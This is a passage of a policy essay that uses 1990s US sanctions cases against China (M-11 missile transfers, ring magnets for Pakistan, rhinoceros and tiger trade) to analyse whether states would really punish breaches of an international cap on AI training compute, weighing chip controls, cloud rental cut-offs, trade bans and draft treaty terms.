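The Missile Technology Control Regime is a set of voluntary export guidelines from 1987 for missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. China never joined it. In 1991, the United States imposed sanctions because Chinese companies had been sending Pakistan technology for the M-11, a short-range missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1996 Congressional Research Service briefing, reports that China promised in writing in February 1992 to follow the guidelines. In return, the United States lifted the sanctions.

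By December 1992 there were reports of new deliveries. On 24 August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on Pakistan's defence ministry and 11 Chinese aerospace organisations, barring them for two years from receiving American government contracts or licensed exports of missile technology. The penalty under American law for transferring complete missiles was much harsher and would have stopped export licences for all arms and many civilian goods. Most American intelligence agencies reportedly came to believe that Pakistan had more than 30 complete M-11s in crates at an air base. They had no photographs of a missile outside its crate, and by September 1996 Washington had not imposed the harsher penalty.

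The milder sanctions were still a problem for American companies because one of the 11 organisations was China Great Wall, which launched satellites. Hughes and Martin Marietta built communications satellites in the United States and shipped them to China for launch, at roughly $40–50 million each. Satellites were not on the list of missile technology, but some of their components were. The State Department argued that the sanctions barred all satellite exports to China, while the Commerce Department argued that they barred none.

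Two days after the announcement, the companies' trade association asked for weaker sanctions. In September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of satellite exports, Martin Marietta's chairman wrote to Vice President Al Gore that the sanctions "present U.S. companies as an unreliable supplier". The head of Hughes asked President Clinton to review the sanctions, and the National Security Council did, reportedly because of these objections. In November Clinton agreed to allow two of seven planned satellites, and on 6 January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites altogether.

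China had conceded nothing by then. American officials had already offered to lift the sanctions in return for a firmer promise, but when Clinton met President Jiang Zemin in Seattle in November, Jiang agreed only to discussions. The exemption is good evidence of self-deterrence because the administration believed the evidence against China and imposed the penalty, then removed the part that hurt American companies most. But protecting those companies may not have been the only reason. Satellite launches also mattered a great deal to China, and some officials wanted good relations so that Beijing would help to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

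The cost to the United States as a whole may have been very small. The Congressional Research Service points out that other launch companies, some of them American, could have gained the business China lost. The losses would have fallen mainly on a few satellite makers, which could reach the White House within weeks.

The exemption also harmed American security. China's satellite launchers were closely related to its long-range missiles. After launches failed in 1995 and 1996, engineers from Hughes and another company, Loral, discussed the causes with Chinese engineers. Air Force analysts reportedly concluded that this advice had helped China improve its missile guidance. Loral denied passing on significant technology but agreed in 2002 to pay a $20 million penalty. The next year, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million.

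In October 1994 China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of exceeding the limits. This settled a dispute over whether the limits applied to the M-11. The promise did not cover missile parts and technology, the exports for which Washington had imposed the sanctions. The United States waived the remaining sanctions on 1 November, about ten months before they would have expired.

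### Magnets for Pakistan's uranium centrifuges

Between December 1994 and mid-1995, the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation reportedly sold 5,000 ring magnets to a Pakistani nuclear laboratory for about $70,000. The magnets went into the top bearings of centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders in which the laboratory enriched uranium. International inspectors had no access to the laboratory. China had joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 1992, and American officials argued that the sale broke the spirit of the treaty, although the magnets weren't on the list of parts that suppliers had agreed to control.

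The penalty under American law was far out of proportion to a $70,000 sale of magnets. If the secretary of state found that a country had "willfully" helped another to get a nuclear bomb, the Export-Import Bank, a government lender that helps foreigners buy American goods, had to stop financing exports to that country. Another provision would have cut off arms licences and bank loans to the Chinese government. Boeing and the reactor builder Westinghouse told the White House that sanctions would hurt their business. Westinghouse had deals pending with the corporation that had sold the magnets.

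Officials considered punishing only that corporation, or imposing sanctions and waiving them at once. On 10 May 1996 they announced that they would impose no sanctions, because they had no proof that China's leaders had known of the sale. Clinton's spokesman said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996) that the United States had no information to contradict Beijing's denial, and that Chinese regulators might not notice such a small sale.

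CIA director John Deutch reportedly said that Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale, and Defense Secretary William Perry agreed. Officials from the agencies with the most interest in trade (the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the trade representative's office) replied that there wasn't enough proof. Their doubt about the evidence is hard to separate from self-deterrence, because officials who expect a penalty to be expensive have a reason to ask for more proof.

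Still, Washington had legitimate reasons for caution. In 1993 it had accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, but an inspection found none. In *Proliferation* (1997), a hearing of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, Robert Einhorn of the State Department said that legal sanctions required much stronger evidence than an ordinary policy judgement did. Washington also wanted China's support for peace talks on Korea, and relations were tense after Chinese missile tests near Taiwan in March 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions* called it "an open secret" that the administration was reluctant to impose sanctions because Beijing might retaliate, possibly against American companies. The potential economic cost was probably an important reason for the decision not to impose them, but it may not have been decisive.

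The threat of sanctions had some effect while the two governments negotiated. In February, Secretary of State Warren Christopher told the Export-Import Bank to suspend financing for new deals in China. Einhorn said that the United States approved no such loans for three months, and he thought the threat had contributed to the outcome. But the Congressional Research Service reports that in April, before the talks had finished, the bank approved a loan guarantee for a sale of Boeing aircraft to China. A guarantee isn't strictly a loan, so both accounts may be true, but the freeze was less complete than Einhorn implied.

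China declared on 11 May that it would not help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors. It did not admit the sale or mention magnets in public, although the Los Angeles Times reported that China had specifically agreed not to sell them. The agreement had no enforcement procedures. Sanctions would not have recovered the magnets, and American officials tacitly accepted that Pakistan could make its own. The gain from curbing this breach was therefore small, and a promise about future exports may have been more useful than punishing past ones.

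### Rhinoceros horn and tiger bone

Only the wildlife case allows a comparison between China and Taiwan, because the United States accused both of the same breach on the same day. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) bans commercial trade in tigers and all five species of rhinoceros. On 7 September 1993 the US interior secretary certified that China and Taiwan were undermining the convention, which gave the president power to ban imports from either. In the *Message to the Congress on Rhinoceros and Tiger Trade* (1993), Clinton gave both until March 1994 to make substantial progress and set them the same tests.

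In April 1994 Clinton banned wildlife imports from Taiwan but imposed no penalty on China. The *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Rhinoceros and Tiger Trade* (1994) attributes the difference to what each had done since the warning.

| | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks of horn and bone | Brought much of its stock under control | Found only a third of the stocks that owners had registered in 1990 |
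| Laws | Publicised new laws on television and posters | Drafted amendments but had not passed them |
| Enforcement | Made many seizures and prosecutions | Made some arrests but few prosecutions |
| View of the CITES committee | Satisfied with the progress but wanted more | Concerned that Taiwan had not carried out agreed steps |
| American decision | No ban, but the certification remained | Ban on wildlife imports |

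These reasons are fairly convincing, because the CITES committee, which was independent of Washington, also thought China had done more. But the committee had not withdrawn its advice that members consider trade bans against both, so Clinton could have followed that advice and punished China as well.

Two cases can't show that Washington spared China because of its size. China had also made more progress than Taiwan, and either difference could explain the result on its own. Separating the two explanations would take a large partner that had done very little or a small one that had done a great deal. China and Taiwan also differed in that China had a veto at the United Nations and the United States had no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Animal People's *Saving marine mammals and tigers* (1994) suggested that the animals' fate depended more on talks over North Korea's nuclear plants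 than on economics or ecology.

In 1994 the United States exported about $17 billion of goods to Taiwan and only about $9 billion to China, so even the difference in market size is less clear than it sounds. If trade influenced the decision, American companies' hopes for future sales in China probably mattered more than their existing sales. A ban on Chinese wildlife products would also have affected very little trade, so retaliation was the only large economic risk.

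The penalty for Taiwan was mild as well. The law allowed a much wider import ban than the one Clinton chose, and he did not order customs officials to enforce his ban until August, as the *Memorandum on Imposition of Prohibitions Pursuant to Section 8(a)(4)* (1994) shows. The ban had little economic cost for the United States. Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt, quoted in a release from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1996), said Clinton had wanted to show the world that the United States took conservation seriously.

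### Whether leniency changed China's conduct

Concern about economic cost clearly softened the missile sanctions and probably helped to prevent the nuclear ones. The wildlife decision is much weaker evidence of leniency towards a large trading partner, because the official explanation is enough to account for it. Mild responses can still change a violator's behaviour, however, and China did change some of its behaviour.

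The change was smallest for missiles. Einhorn said in 1997 that the United States had no reason to think China had exported complete missiles covered by its 1994 promise, though transfers of parts and technology were still a concern. Press reports described deliveries of M-11 parts in 1995 and Chinese help with a missile factory in Pakistan, which China denied. If the reports were right, China kept its promise but continued transfers that the promise didn't cover. The Congressional Research Service argued that such technology could be more dangerous than finished missiles, because the buyer can use it to learn to make its own.

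China also used much the same promise to end two rounds of sanctions. It agreed to follow the missile guidelines in 1992 to have the first round lifted, and reaffirmed that commitment in 1994 to have the second lifted. If a violator can end a penalty by repeating a promise it has already broken, it loses little by breaking the promise again.

The nuclear promise seems to have had more effect. In May 1997, according to the Acronym Institute, China told its exporters to check whether a foreign nuclear plant was open to international inspectors before selling to it. That autumn China issued formal nuclear export controls, joined a group of nuclear suppliers and promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015) lists these steps but also describes evidence that the promise was not fully kept. American intelligence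 named China as the "principal supplier" for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996, just after the promise, and as late as 2003 could not rule out continuing contacts with the programme.

China may have tightened its nuclear rules partly to bring into force a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States that had been dormant since 1985. The agreement could take effect only if the president certified that China was not helping other countries to acquire nuclear weapons. Einhorn told the Senate that it would bring major benefits to both countries. American reactor builders therefore had a reason to want China to follow the rules, whereas the satellite makers had mainly wanted Washington to stop punishing China.

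Chinese officials could see how rarely the United States imposed sanctions. A table that the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs published in April 1997 lists ten alleged Chinese transfers of weapons or related technology reported in the press since December 1992. The United States had imposed sanctions over only one, the M-11 equipment, and had then waived them. Some of the reports may have been wrong, and some of the transfers may have broken no rule. But even if only half of the cases deserved a penalty, just one in five had led to sanctions, so China had reason to think a response only about 20 percent likely. In the earlier example, a state that stood to gain 40 from cheating would cheat at that probability.

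Stronger pressure may have worked better. The Congressional Research Service attributes China's first commitments, in 1992, to several pressures, including its isolation after the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and fear of losing normal tariff rates in the American market. A ban on satellite exports to China from September 2001 offers a rough test of the penalty that Clinton had abandoned. The United States imposed the ban over new missile transfers and kept it in place, and China published its first detailed controls on missile exports in August 2002. The timing suggests that the ban helped, but China also wanted a good atmosphere for a summit that October, and it had already lost its foreign launch business before the ban began.

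Even then, the transfers did not stop. In 2014 an American official still described China's economy as the main source of advanced technology and materials for the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea. Leniency can't fully explain China's conduct, because Beijing had its own reasons for these exports. Einhorn thought China had deliberately chosen to strengthen Pakistan, an old friend, against India. If that mattered more to Beijing than launching satellites, China might have kept helping Pakistan even if Clinton had fully enforced the 1993 sanctions.

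## Punishing a breach of AI limits: the measures and who would bear their cost

The satellite ban that Washington gave up in 1994 would have cost China money but would not have stopped missile parts from reaching Pakistan. A penalty for breaking AI limits could do more to hinder the violation itself, because training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and the two sides as level in AI models.

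Suppose again that China has trained a model well above an agreed cap. The table compares the main economic penalties, leaving out the alternatives of sabotage and military strikes. The last column is partly guesswork, based on how China has responded to American measures since 2025.

| Penalty | Who pays | Harm to China | Speed | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop selling AI chips | Nvidia and other sellers, but little, because China buys few | Slower growth in computing power | Months to years | Uncertain; possibly minerals |
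| Stop selling and servicing chipmaking machines | American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, for which China is a major customer | Fewer and worse Chinese chips | Years, or less if servicing stops | Strong, with pressure on the Netherlands and Japan |
| Cut off rented computing power | Data centre owners, many of them in South-East Asia | Loss of up to a third of its advanced computing power | Days, if owners obey | None by late November 2026, but China has kept the option |
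| Bar Chinese AI products | Cloud companies and users | Lost sales, but little harm to models that anyone can download | Weeks | Probably mild |
| Cut off trade or banks | Whole economies | Large, but only loosely connected to AI | Days for banks, months for goods | Severe, probably starting with minerals |

### Denying chips and chipmaking tools

Stopping AI chip sales to China would now cost the United States little. It already forbids the sale of its best chips there, and Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they are allowed to buy. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, models how a break in the whole semiconductor trade, not just in AI chips, could do lasting harm as American firms lose Chinese sales and then have less to spend on research.

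China would find the chips hard to replace. According to a text published by the Hudson Institute, another think tank, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. The text also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

Denying China chipmaking machines would keep it from closing that gap. Tech Policy Press calls these machines perhaps the most genuine chokepoint in the contest, but describes how China has worked around losing access to the best ones. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has used older machines to make chips a few generations behind the best, and has reportedly made chips one step more advanced at high cost. Dutch and Japanese companies would bear much of the cost of tighter controls, and their governments would have to agree to them.

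None of this would stop a training run that had already begun, because the violator would keep the chips it had. How much a ban on chip sales could constrain the next run depends on the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes forbidding any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though perhaps only 40 percent of that in practice. About 760 of them, the number at which the November 2026 rule on rented chips begins to apply, would reach the proposed cap in 38 days. China already has far more chips than that, so a ban on further sales couldn't stop it from breaking a cap this low, though it could do a lot to hinder a run that needed 100,000 chips.

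The number of chips needed also falls as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years at the slowest of those rates and fewer than 30 at the fastest. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) call the level of computing power at which a control stops working the "enforcement breaking point". Chip denial constrains a violator only until its training needs fall to that point, and nobody knows when that will happen.

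### Cutting off rented computing power

Cutting off China's access to rented chips would be a faster penalty. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected these chips to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their top models on rented Nvidia chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

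In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimate that the American lead in computing power in 2027 would double, from 6 times what Chinese firms have to 12 times, if Washington strictly controlled rentals, stopped smuggling and withdrew its licences for the H200. This is roughly consistent with the Institute for Progress forecast. If China lost the rented third and the 7 percent expected from smuggling, it would keep about 60 percent of its computing power, and a sixfold American lead would become tenfold. The loss of the H200s could account for most of the remaining increase to twelvefold.

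Cutting off a tenant also costs the chips' owners less than the full rent, because they can rent the chips to somebody else. At $2 an hour each, a fairly typical price in 2025, a million H100s would earn about $17.5 billion a year. If new tenants paid 20 percent less, the owners would lose about $3.5 billion a year. That would be a serious loss for a few companies in Malaysia, but small compared with the cost of a break in trade.

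A government planning to break a cap would run the forbidden training at home rather than in a foreign data centre that Washington could inspect. Losing its rented chips would still hurt, because its companies would have to bring their ordinary work home and compete for the same machines, but the government could give the forbidden run priority. A cut-off would therefore slow Chinese AI in general more reliably than it would slow the forbidden run. Washington would also lose some information because, as the Carnegie Endowment points out, renting to Chinese technology companies gives the United States a view of what they are doing.

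Smuggling reduces the effect of every chip penalty. Epoch AI, a research group, describes an American indictment over the diversion of $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. This figure is hard to reconcile with the Institute for Progress forecast unless China's total is very large, so at least one of the estimates may be far off. Either way, China has probably acquired enough restricted chips for several large training runs.

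### Why chip controls make a poor threat

Denying chips can slow the forbidden activity, so it can be a constraining sanction, the kind Kustra's model suggests a state may impose for its own sake. But Washington has already imposed most of these controls, so it can no longer threaten to impose them.

Suppose that losing all American chips and all rented computing power would do China 50 units of harm. If existing controls already do 40, tightening them could add only 10. If China stood to gain 15 from cheating, it would cheat even if it were certain of being caught and punished. Washington could threaten the other 40 only by first restoring the sales, which would give China the chips.

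In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment suggested that Washington might be leaving rentals unregulated deliberately, partly to preserve leverage for later. Six months later, Washington used much of that leverage without asking China for anything in return. This may have been sensible if the aim was to slow Chinese AI, but Washington now has less to withhold if China breaks a future agreement.

A control also deters less if Beijing expects Washington to trade it away. In 2025 the United States gave up several new controls in exchange for minerals, some within weeks of imposing them, so Beijing could reasonably expect to bargain its way out of the next penalty too. If a chip ban would do 60 units of harm over a year, but Beijing expects to have it lifted after two months by withholding minerals, it expects only 10 units of harm. The November rule may have begun to change that expectation, provided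 Washington doesn't trade it away as well.

These reversals also gave China a reason to rely less on the chips. AI Central, a newsletter, argues that each one showed Chinese planners that politics could cut off their supply at any time. On 5 November 2025, days after the truce, Beijing ordered state-funded data centres to stop buying or using foreign AI chips, according to FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025). But China had launched a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024, before most of the reversals, so they can't be the main cause of its push to rely less on foreign chips.

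In the Rhodium Group scenarios, the American lead in computing power depends heavily on whether this effort succeeds. Under strict American enforcement, the lead reaches 17 times by 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows quickly. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers, the lead is 5 times with slow growth and 3 times with fast growth. Denying China computing power therefore has the most effect when China is least able to replace what it has lost, and an American president deciding whether to punish a breach in 2028 might not know how quickly Chinese production would grow. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled mix of the two policies, partly because fear of Chinese retaliation will keep Washington from committing to either.

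### Barring AI products, or cutting trade altogether

A state could also refuse to let a violator sell its AI abroad. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed a way to make this routine. An international body would certify countries whose oversight of AI met common standards. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

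The proposal would spread the cost across many states, and withdrawing a certificate looks more like a regulator's decision than an act of economic war. The scheme would work best while few products contain AI. Once companies use AI to design and make nearly everything, banning goods with Chinese AI in their supply chains would be close to banning Chinese goods. Governments would then want exemptions, and the members deciding whether to withdraw China's certificate would face the same costs that restrain them now.

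A narrower ban on chatbots and AI models would do little economic harm to the state imposing it, but it might also have very little effect. Italy's data protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and China publicly criticised bans of this sort but imposed no obvious trade penalty. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that Chinese models spread through the same infrastructure that gives the United States its advantage in chips and cloud services. Washington could order the data centres' owners to stop running them. However, many of these models are free to download, so their developers may earn nothing when a foreign data centre uses one, and the data centre and its customers would lose more than the developers. Anyone who already had a copy could keep it, since the largest such models take up only about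 a terabyte, according to Barnett, and fit on a portable drive.

A broad trade or banking ban would hurt China, but the losses would fall on toy factories as well as AI companies, and Beijing could protect a forbidden training project from them. It is also hard to imagine a government risking its supply of rare earths and several percent of national spending over one data centre, unless it thought the data centre was about to produce something extremely dangerous.

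### If the United States breaks the limit

Suppose inspectors catch an American company training above the cap with Washington's approval. The United States has most of the world's AI chips in its own data centres, so it could finish the forbidden run without importing anything. Foreign governments could therefore only slow later runs or punish the United States for this one.

| Punishing state | What it could withhold | Effect on American AI | What it would risk |
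|---|---|---|---|
| China | Refined rare earths, gallium and other minerals; electronics | Indirect, after carmakers and arms companies had felt it | The trade truce, exports to the United States, and its future hold on minerals |
| Netherlands and the rest of the EU | Chipmaking machines; the European market for AI products | Slow for machines, quick but limited for lost sales | Tariffs, American cloud and AI services, military support |
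| Taiwan and South Korea | AI chips and the memory that goes with them | Severe within months | Their most valuable exports and American protection |

The countries that could do most to slow American AI are among those that rely most on American protection. Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's best chips and would need American help in a war with China. South Korea makes much of the advanced memory used with those chips and hosts American troops. Neither government would be likely to stop these sales because the United States had broken a computing cap, even if its scientists were very alarmed. The Netherlands is a little freer to stop selling its chipmaking machines, but the United States could retaliate by withholding the light source for the most advanced ones, which is made in San Diego.

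China is the only one of these states that has recently made Washington back down. Besides rare earths and gallium, it produces about 80 percent of the world's natural graphite, according to The Straits Times. The rare earth controls that it announced in October 2025 and then suspended show that Beijing has considered using mineral controls against AI development. They provided for case-by-case review of rare earths meant for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses.

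Those controls would be hard to use against the United States alone, because most of the factories that make its chips are in Taiwan and South Korea. China would have to cut off other countries that had broken no rule, or accept that the controls would hurt Ford before they hurt an AI company. Washington's concessions in 2025 were also fairly small, since it gave up only new controls. Abandoning a model that officials thought would bring a lasting military lead would be much harder, so the same pressure might fail.

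China could also leave the agreement and train forbidden models itself. It wouldn't lose any trade by doing so, but it has perhaps a sixth of the computing power available in the United States. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites an estimate that China's models are about seven months behind. The threat of a renewed race might not worry an American president who expected to win it very much, but a president who feared the race itself, whoever won, would take it seriously.

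### Europe's restraint towards Washington

The EU's recent trade disputes with Washington suggest how it would treat an American breach of AI limits. After President Trump raised tariffs in 2025, the EU prepared but never imposed tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. In July it accepted an American tariff of 15 percent on most of its exports and suspended its entire list. In a joint statement the next month, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. It also did not use its law against economic coercion, in force since 2023, which would let it restrict American services and investment.

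Europe's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the July deal partly by saying it was about security and Ukraine as well as trade. European governments feared that they would lose American weapons and support if a trade war broke out while Russia was still fighting. This was self-deterrence in a broad sense, because the loss they feared was mostly military. The missing tariffs also have a simpler explanation. A tariff on American goods raises prices for Europeans, so a government might decline to impose one even if it expected no retaliation.

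In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries to make Denmark give up Greenland. This time several leaders spoke openly of using the coercion law, and the European Parliament stopped work on approving the trade deal. Trump dropped the threat within days. European anger may have contributed, but so may falling share prices and a separate understanding with the head of NATO. Europe came closer to punishment when the dispute was about territory, much as it had with Russia after the destruction of MH17, but it still did not punish Washington.

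The EU has been bolder towards American companies than towards the American government. In September 2025 the European Commission reportedly delayed a fine on Google because Šefčovič was worried about trade, then fined the company €2.95 billion a few days later. In December it fined the social network X €120 million, and Washington responded with visa bans on several Europeans, including a former commissioner. These cases make it fairly plausible that the EU would fine an American AI company for breaking European law. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a general-purpose model developer's worldwide turnover, and lets the Commission order a model off the European market.

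A European fine of 3 percent of turnover wouldn't make Washington obey an international cap. A company that expected a large lead from a forbidden model could pay it, or stop selling the model in Europe, which would leave Europeans without it while Americans kept it. A group of medium-sized countries could jointly ban AI services from any state that broke the cap, but Washington could offer each member better terms for leaving the group, and the first to leave would probably get the best ones.

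Europe had an earlier chance to punish the United States over an arms agreement. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran while inspectors were still finding that Iran complied (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The EU objected and forbade its companies to obey the renewed American sanctions, but most large European companies left Iran anyway. The EU imposed no penalty on the United States.

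### Whether alarmed leaders would enforce the rule

Barnett raises the worry that leaders might be unwilling to commit to punishing violations, especially by force. His one-sentence answer is that leaders concerned enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be concerned enough to follow through.

This argument has some merit. A government that has told its own companies to stop training larger models has made a large sacrifice, and would look foolish if it then let a rival go ahead. Both sides would also be alarmed, and if Beijing were as frightened as Washington, it would be less inclined to cheat and would seldom need to be punished.

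Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that a treaty would need strong enforcement. They argue that a race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, would be disastrous for everyone. Each state would therefore prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do so. They call this a trust dilemma, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would rather cheat whatever the other does.

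As their text describes the game, each state in their example gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent, even with no penalty for racing.

This result depends on the payoff of 2. Suppose leaders believed that a somewhat larger model would be safe enough and very profitable, so that racing alone was worth 12. A state would then cheat even if it were certain that its rival would comply, unless the expected penalty were more than 2. If inspectors catch 80 percent of breaches and a response is 90 percent likely, a penalty of about 3 is enough. If a response is only 20 percent likely, the penalty has to be above 12.5. Self-deterrence, which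 makes a response less likely, therefore matters a great deal in this second game, although it hardly matters in the first.

Katzke and Futerman would probably accept part of this. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because its military and civilian uses are so hard to separate, and they are optimistic only about controlling superintelligence. A cap on training falls between the two cases. It might be meant to prevent superintelligence, but a model slightly over the cap would look like an ordinary commercial product.

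Barnett's argument has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the alarm that produced the agreement will last until somebody breaks it. Suppose a president thinks that one forbidden run carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do 5,000 units of harm, so stopping the run is worth 50. After five quiet years, which a successful cap would help to produce, the president's successor puts the chance at 0.2 percent, and stopping an identical run is worth 10. If a penalty would do their own country 15 units of harm, the first president would readily impose it, but the second would let the breach pass.

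A first breach may also be small. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous, so they recommend a low cap. But under a low cap, most breaches will be harmless, and everyone will know it. A run 20 percent above the cap would probably produce nothing frightening, and officials would struggle to persuade their cabinet to risk the supply of rare earths over it.

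The cost of a break would rise as economies came to depend on AI, which Barnett describes in the same work as a separate danger. People would rely on AI at work and at home, investors would have paid for data centres on the assumption that progress would continue, and AI companies would lobby against restraint. A government might also be using AI services from the country it was supposed to punish.

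Restraining oneself and punishing others are also separate decisions, and different people lose from each. The United States limited its own missile exports under the same guidelines that it accused China of breaking, but it exempted satellites from the penalty when two American companies complained. Sincere support for a rule didn't guarantee its enforcement in that case, though the comparison isn't decisive, because missile parts for Pakistan were much less frightening than superintelligence would be. A state may also sign an AI agreement for reasons other than alarm. China might want a cap mainly because it would slow the United States, and would then have little interest in punishing a smaller country that broke it.

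Barnett is probably right about a flagrant breach soon after signing, when the same leaders are in office and still afraid. A modest breach some years later, which a careful violator would choose, is a much harder case.

### What draft agreements provide for

Existing arms agreements offer few useful penalties against peers. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but can't punish anyone itself, as Wasil and colleagues explain, and on the Security Council both the United States and China have vetoes. When Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and then suspended its participation, the American response included revoking the visas of Russian inspectors. (The United States had by then imposed most of its economic sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, so it had little left to add.)

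The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is unusually specific for an AI proposal. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would judge whether a state had broken the rules. It could demand extra monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, or "call for sanctions". Under a later article, trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come before sabotage or military action.

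The draft doesn't specify which trade a state should cut, by how much or for how long, and it has no arrangement for sharing the losses. It also sets a demanding pace. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, whereas the EU needed about five months to agree on serious sanctions against Russia in 2014. Special inspections of a suspected site require consensus on the council, so if there are only two members, either could apparently block an inspection of its own data centre.

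Other proposals are less specific about punishment. In *Part III*, a study of chips with built-in controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) focus on detecting violations and assume that states can then deter them through various kinds of retaliation. Finke considers a future in which states hold keys that can switch off one another's AI infrastructure, but prefers to plan for one in which they don't hold such keys. Great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke adds that a good reputation is worth most if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. A state that expected AI to let it manage without foreign trade would have much less to fear from any of the penalties above.

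One clause in the draft by Scher and colleagues commits states not to answer "measured Protective Actions" with reprisals or sanctions. These actions include cyberattacks on a data centre, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Trade restrictions come earlier and seem to fall outside the clause. If so, a state could claim protection from economic reprisals for bombing an illegal data centre, but not for merely stopping chip sales to its owner.

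## Making the threat credible before a breach

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a council call for sanctions, but governments would choose the penalty only after a breach, when each could see what it stood to lose. Some analysts think governments could overcome much of their self-deterrence by preparing earlier. Governments might promise to punish jointly, find other sources for the goods a violator could withhold, write the penalty into law so that it starts automatically, or agree on steps small enough that no government would be afraid to take them.

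### Joint punishment

The best-known plan for joint punishment is "collective resilience", which the political scientist Victor Cha (2023) described to Congress in *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics*. By Cha's count, China has used trade to punish eighteen countries since 2008, over matters such as contact with Taiwan. Most depend on China much more than China depends on them, but many also sell China something it buys from hardly anyone else. Japan, for example, supplies more than 90 percent of China's imports of silver powder, which is used in solar panels. Cha proposes that these countries promise to restrict such sales together if China acts against any one of them, much as NATO members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

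Cha would start with the G7 and Australia, which are too large for China to coerce easily one at a time. In 2022 they supplied more than 70 percent of China's imports in each of 395 categories of goods. These sales were worth $37 billion, almost three-quarters of it from the United States, Australia and Canada.

That is a modest threat, since China imported about $2.7 trillion of goods that year. Some of the 395 could matter far more than their price, as the wire connectors did for Boeing. But Cha's examples also include French brandy and grass seed for football pitches, which China could easily do without. Cha admits that losing any one product wouldn't change Beijing's behaviour, and relies on the combined inconvenience of losing many. That might protect Lithuania from an import ban, but it probably wouldn't stop China from training a model it expected to give it a military lead.

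Under an AI cap, the pact would be more useful for protecting the states that impose the penalty. Suppose the Netherlands stopped servicing chipmaking machines in China after a breach, and China responded by holding back simple chips for cars, as it did over Nexperia. The pact's other members would then retaliate too, so the Dutch would not have to wait for Washington and Beijing to settle the dispute.

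Joint action makes a penalty harsher, but it may not reduce the losses of the states that impose it. Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues (2023), in *Brothers in Arms*, modelled the sanctions on Iran from 2012 and on Russia from 2014, using trade data for 141 countries and regions. For each coalition member, they compared acting alone with joining all the others. Joining increased the average harm that a member did to Iran by about 20 percent and to Russia by 12 percent, because the target had fewer other countries to trade with. The average member's own loss from the Russia sanctions fell by 4.5 percent, but its loss from the Iran sanctions rose by about 15 percent, because the members had all banned Iranian oil and had to compete for the same replacements.

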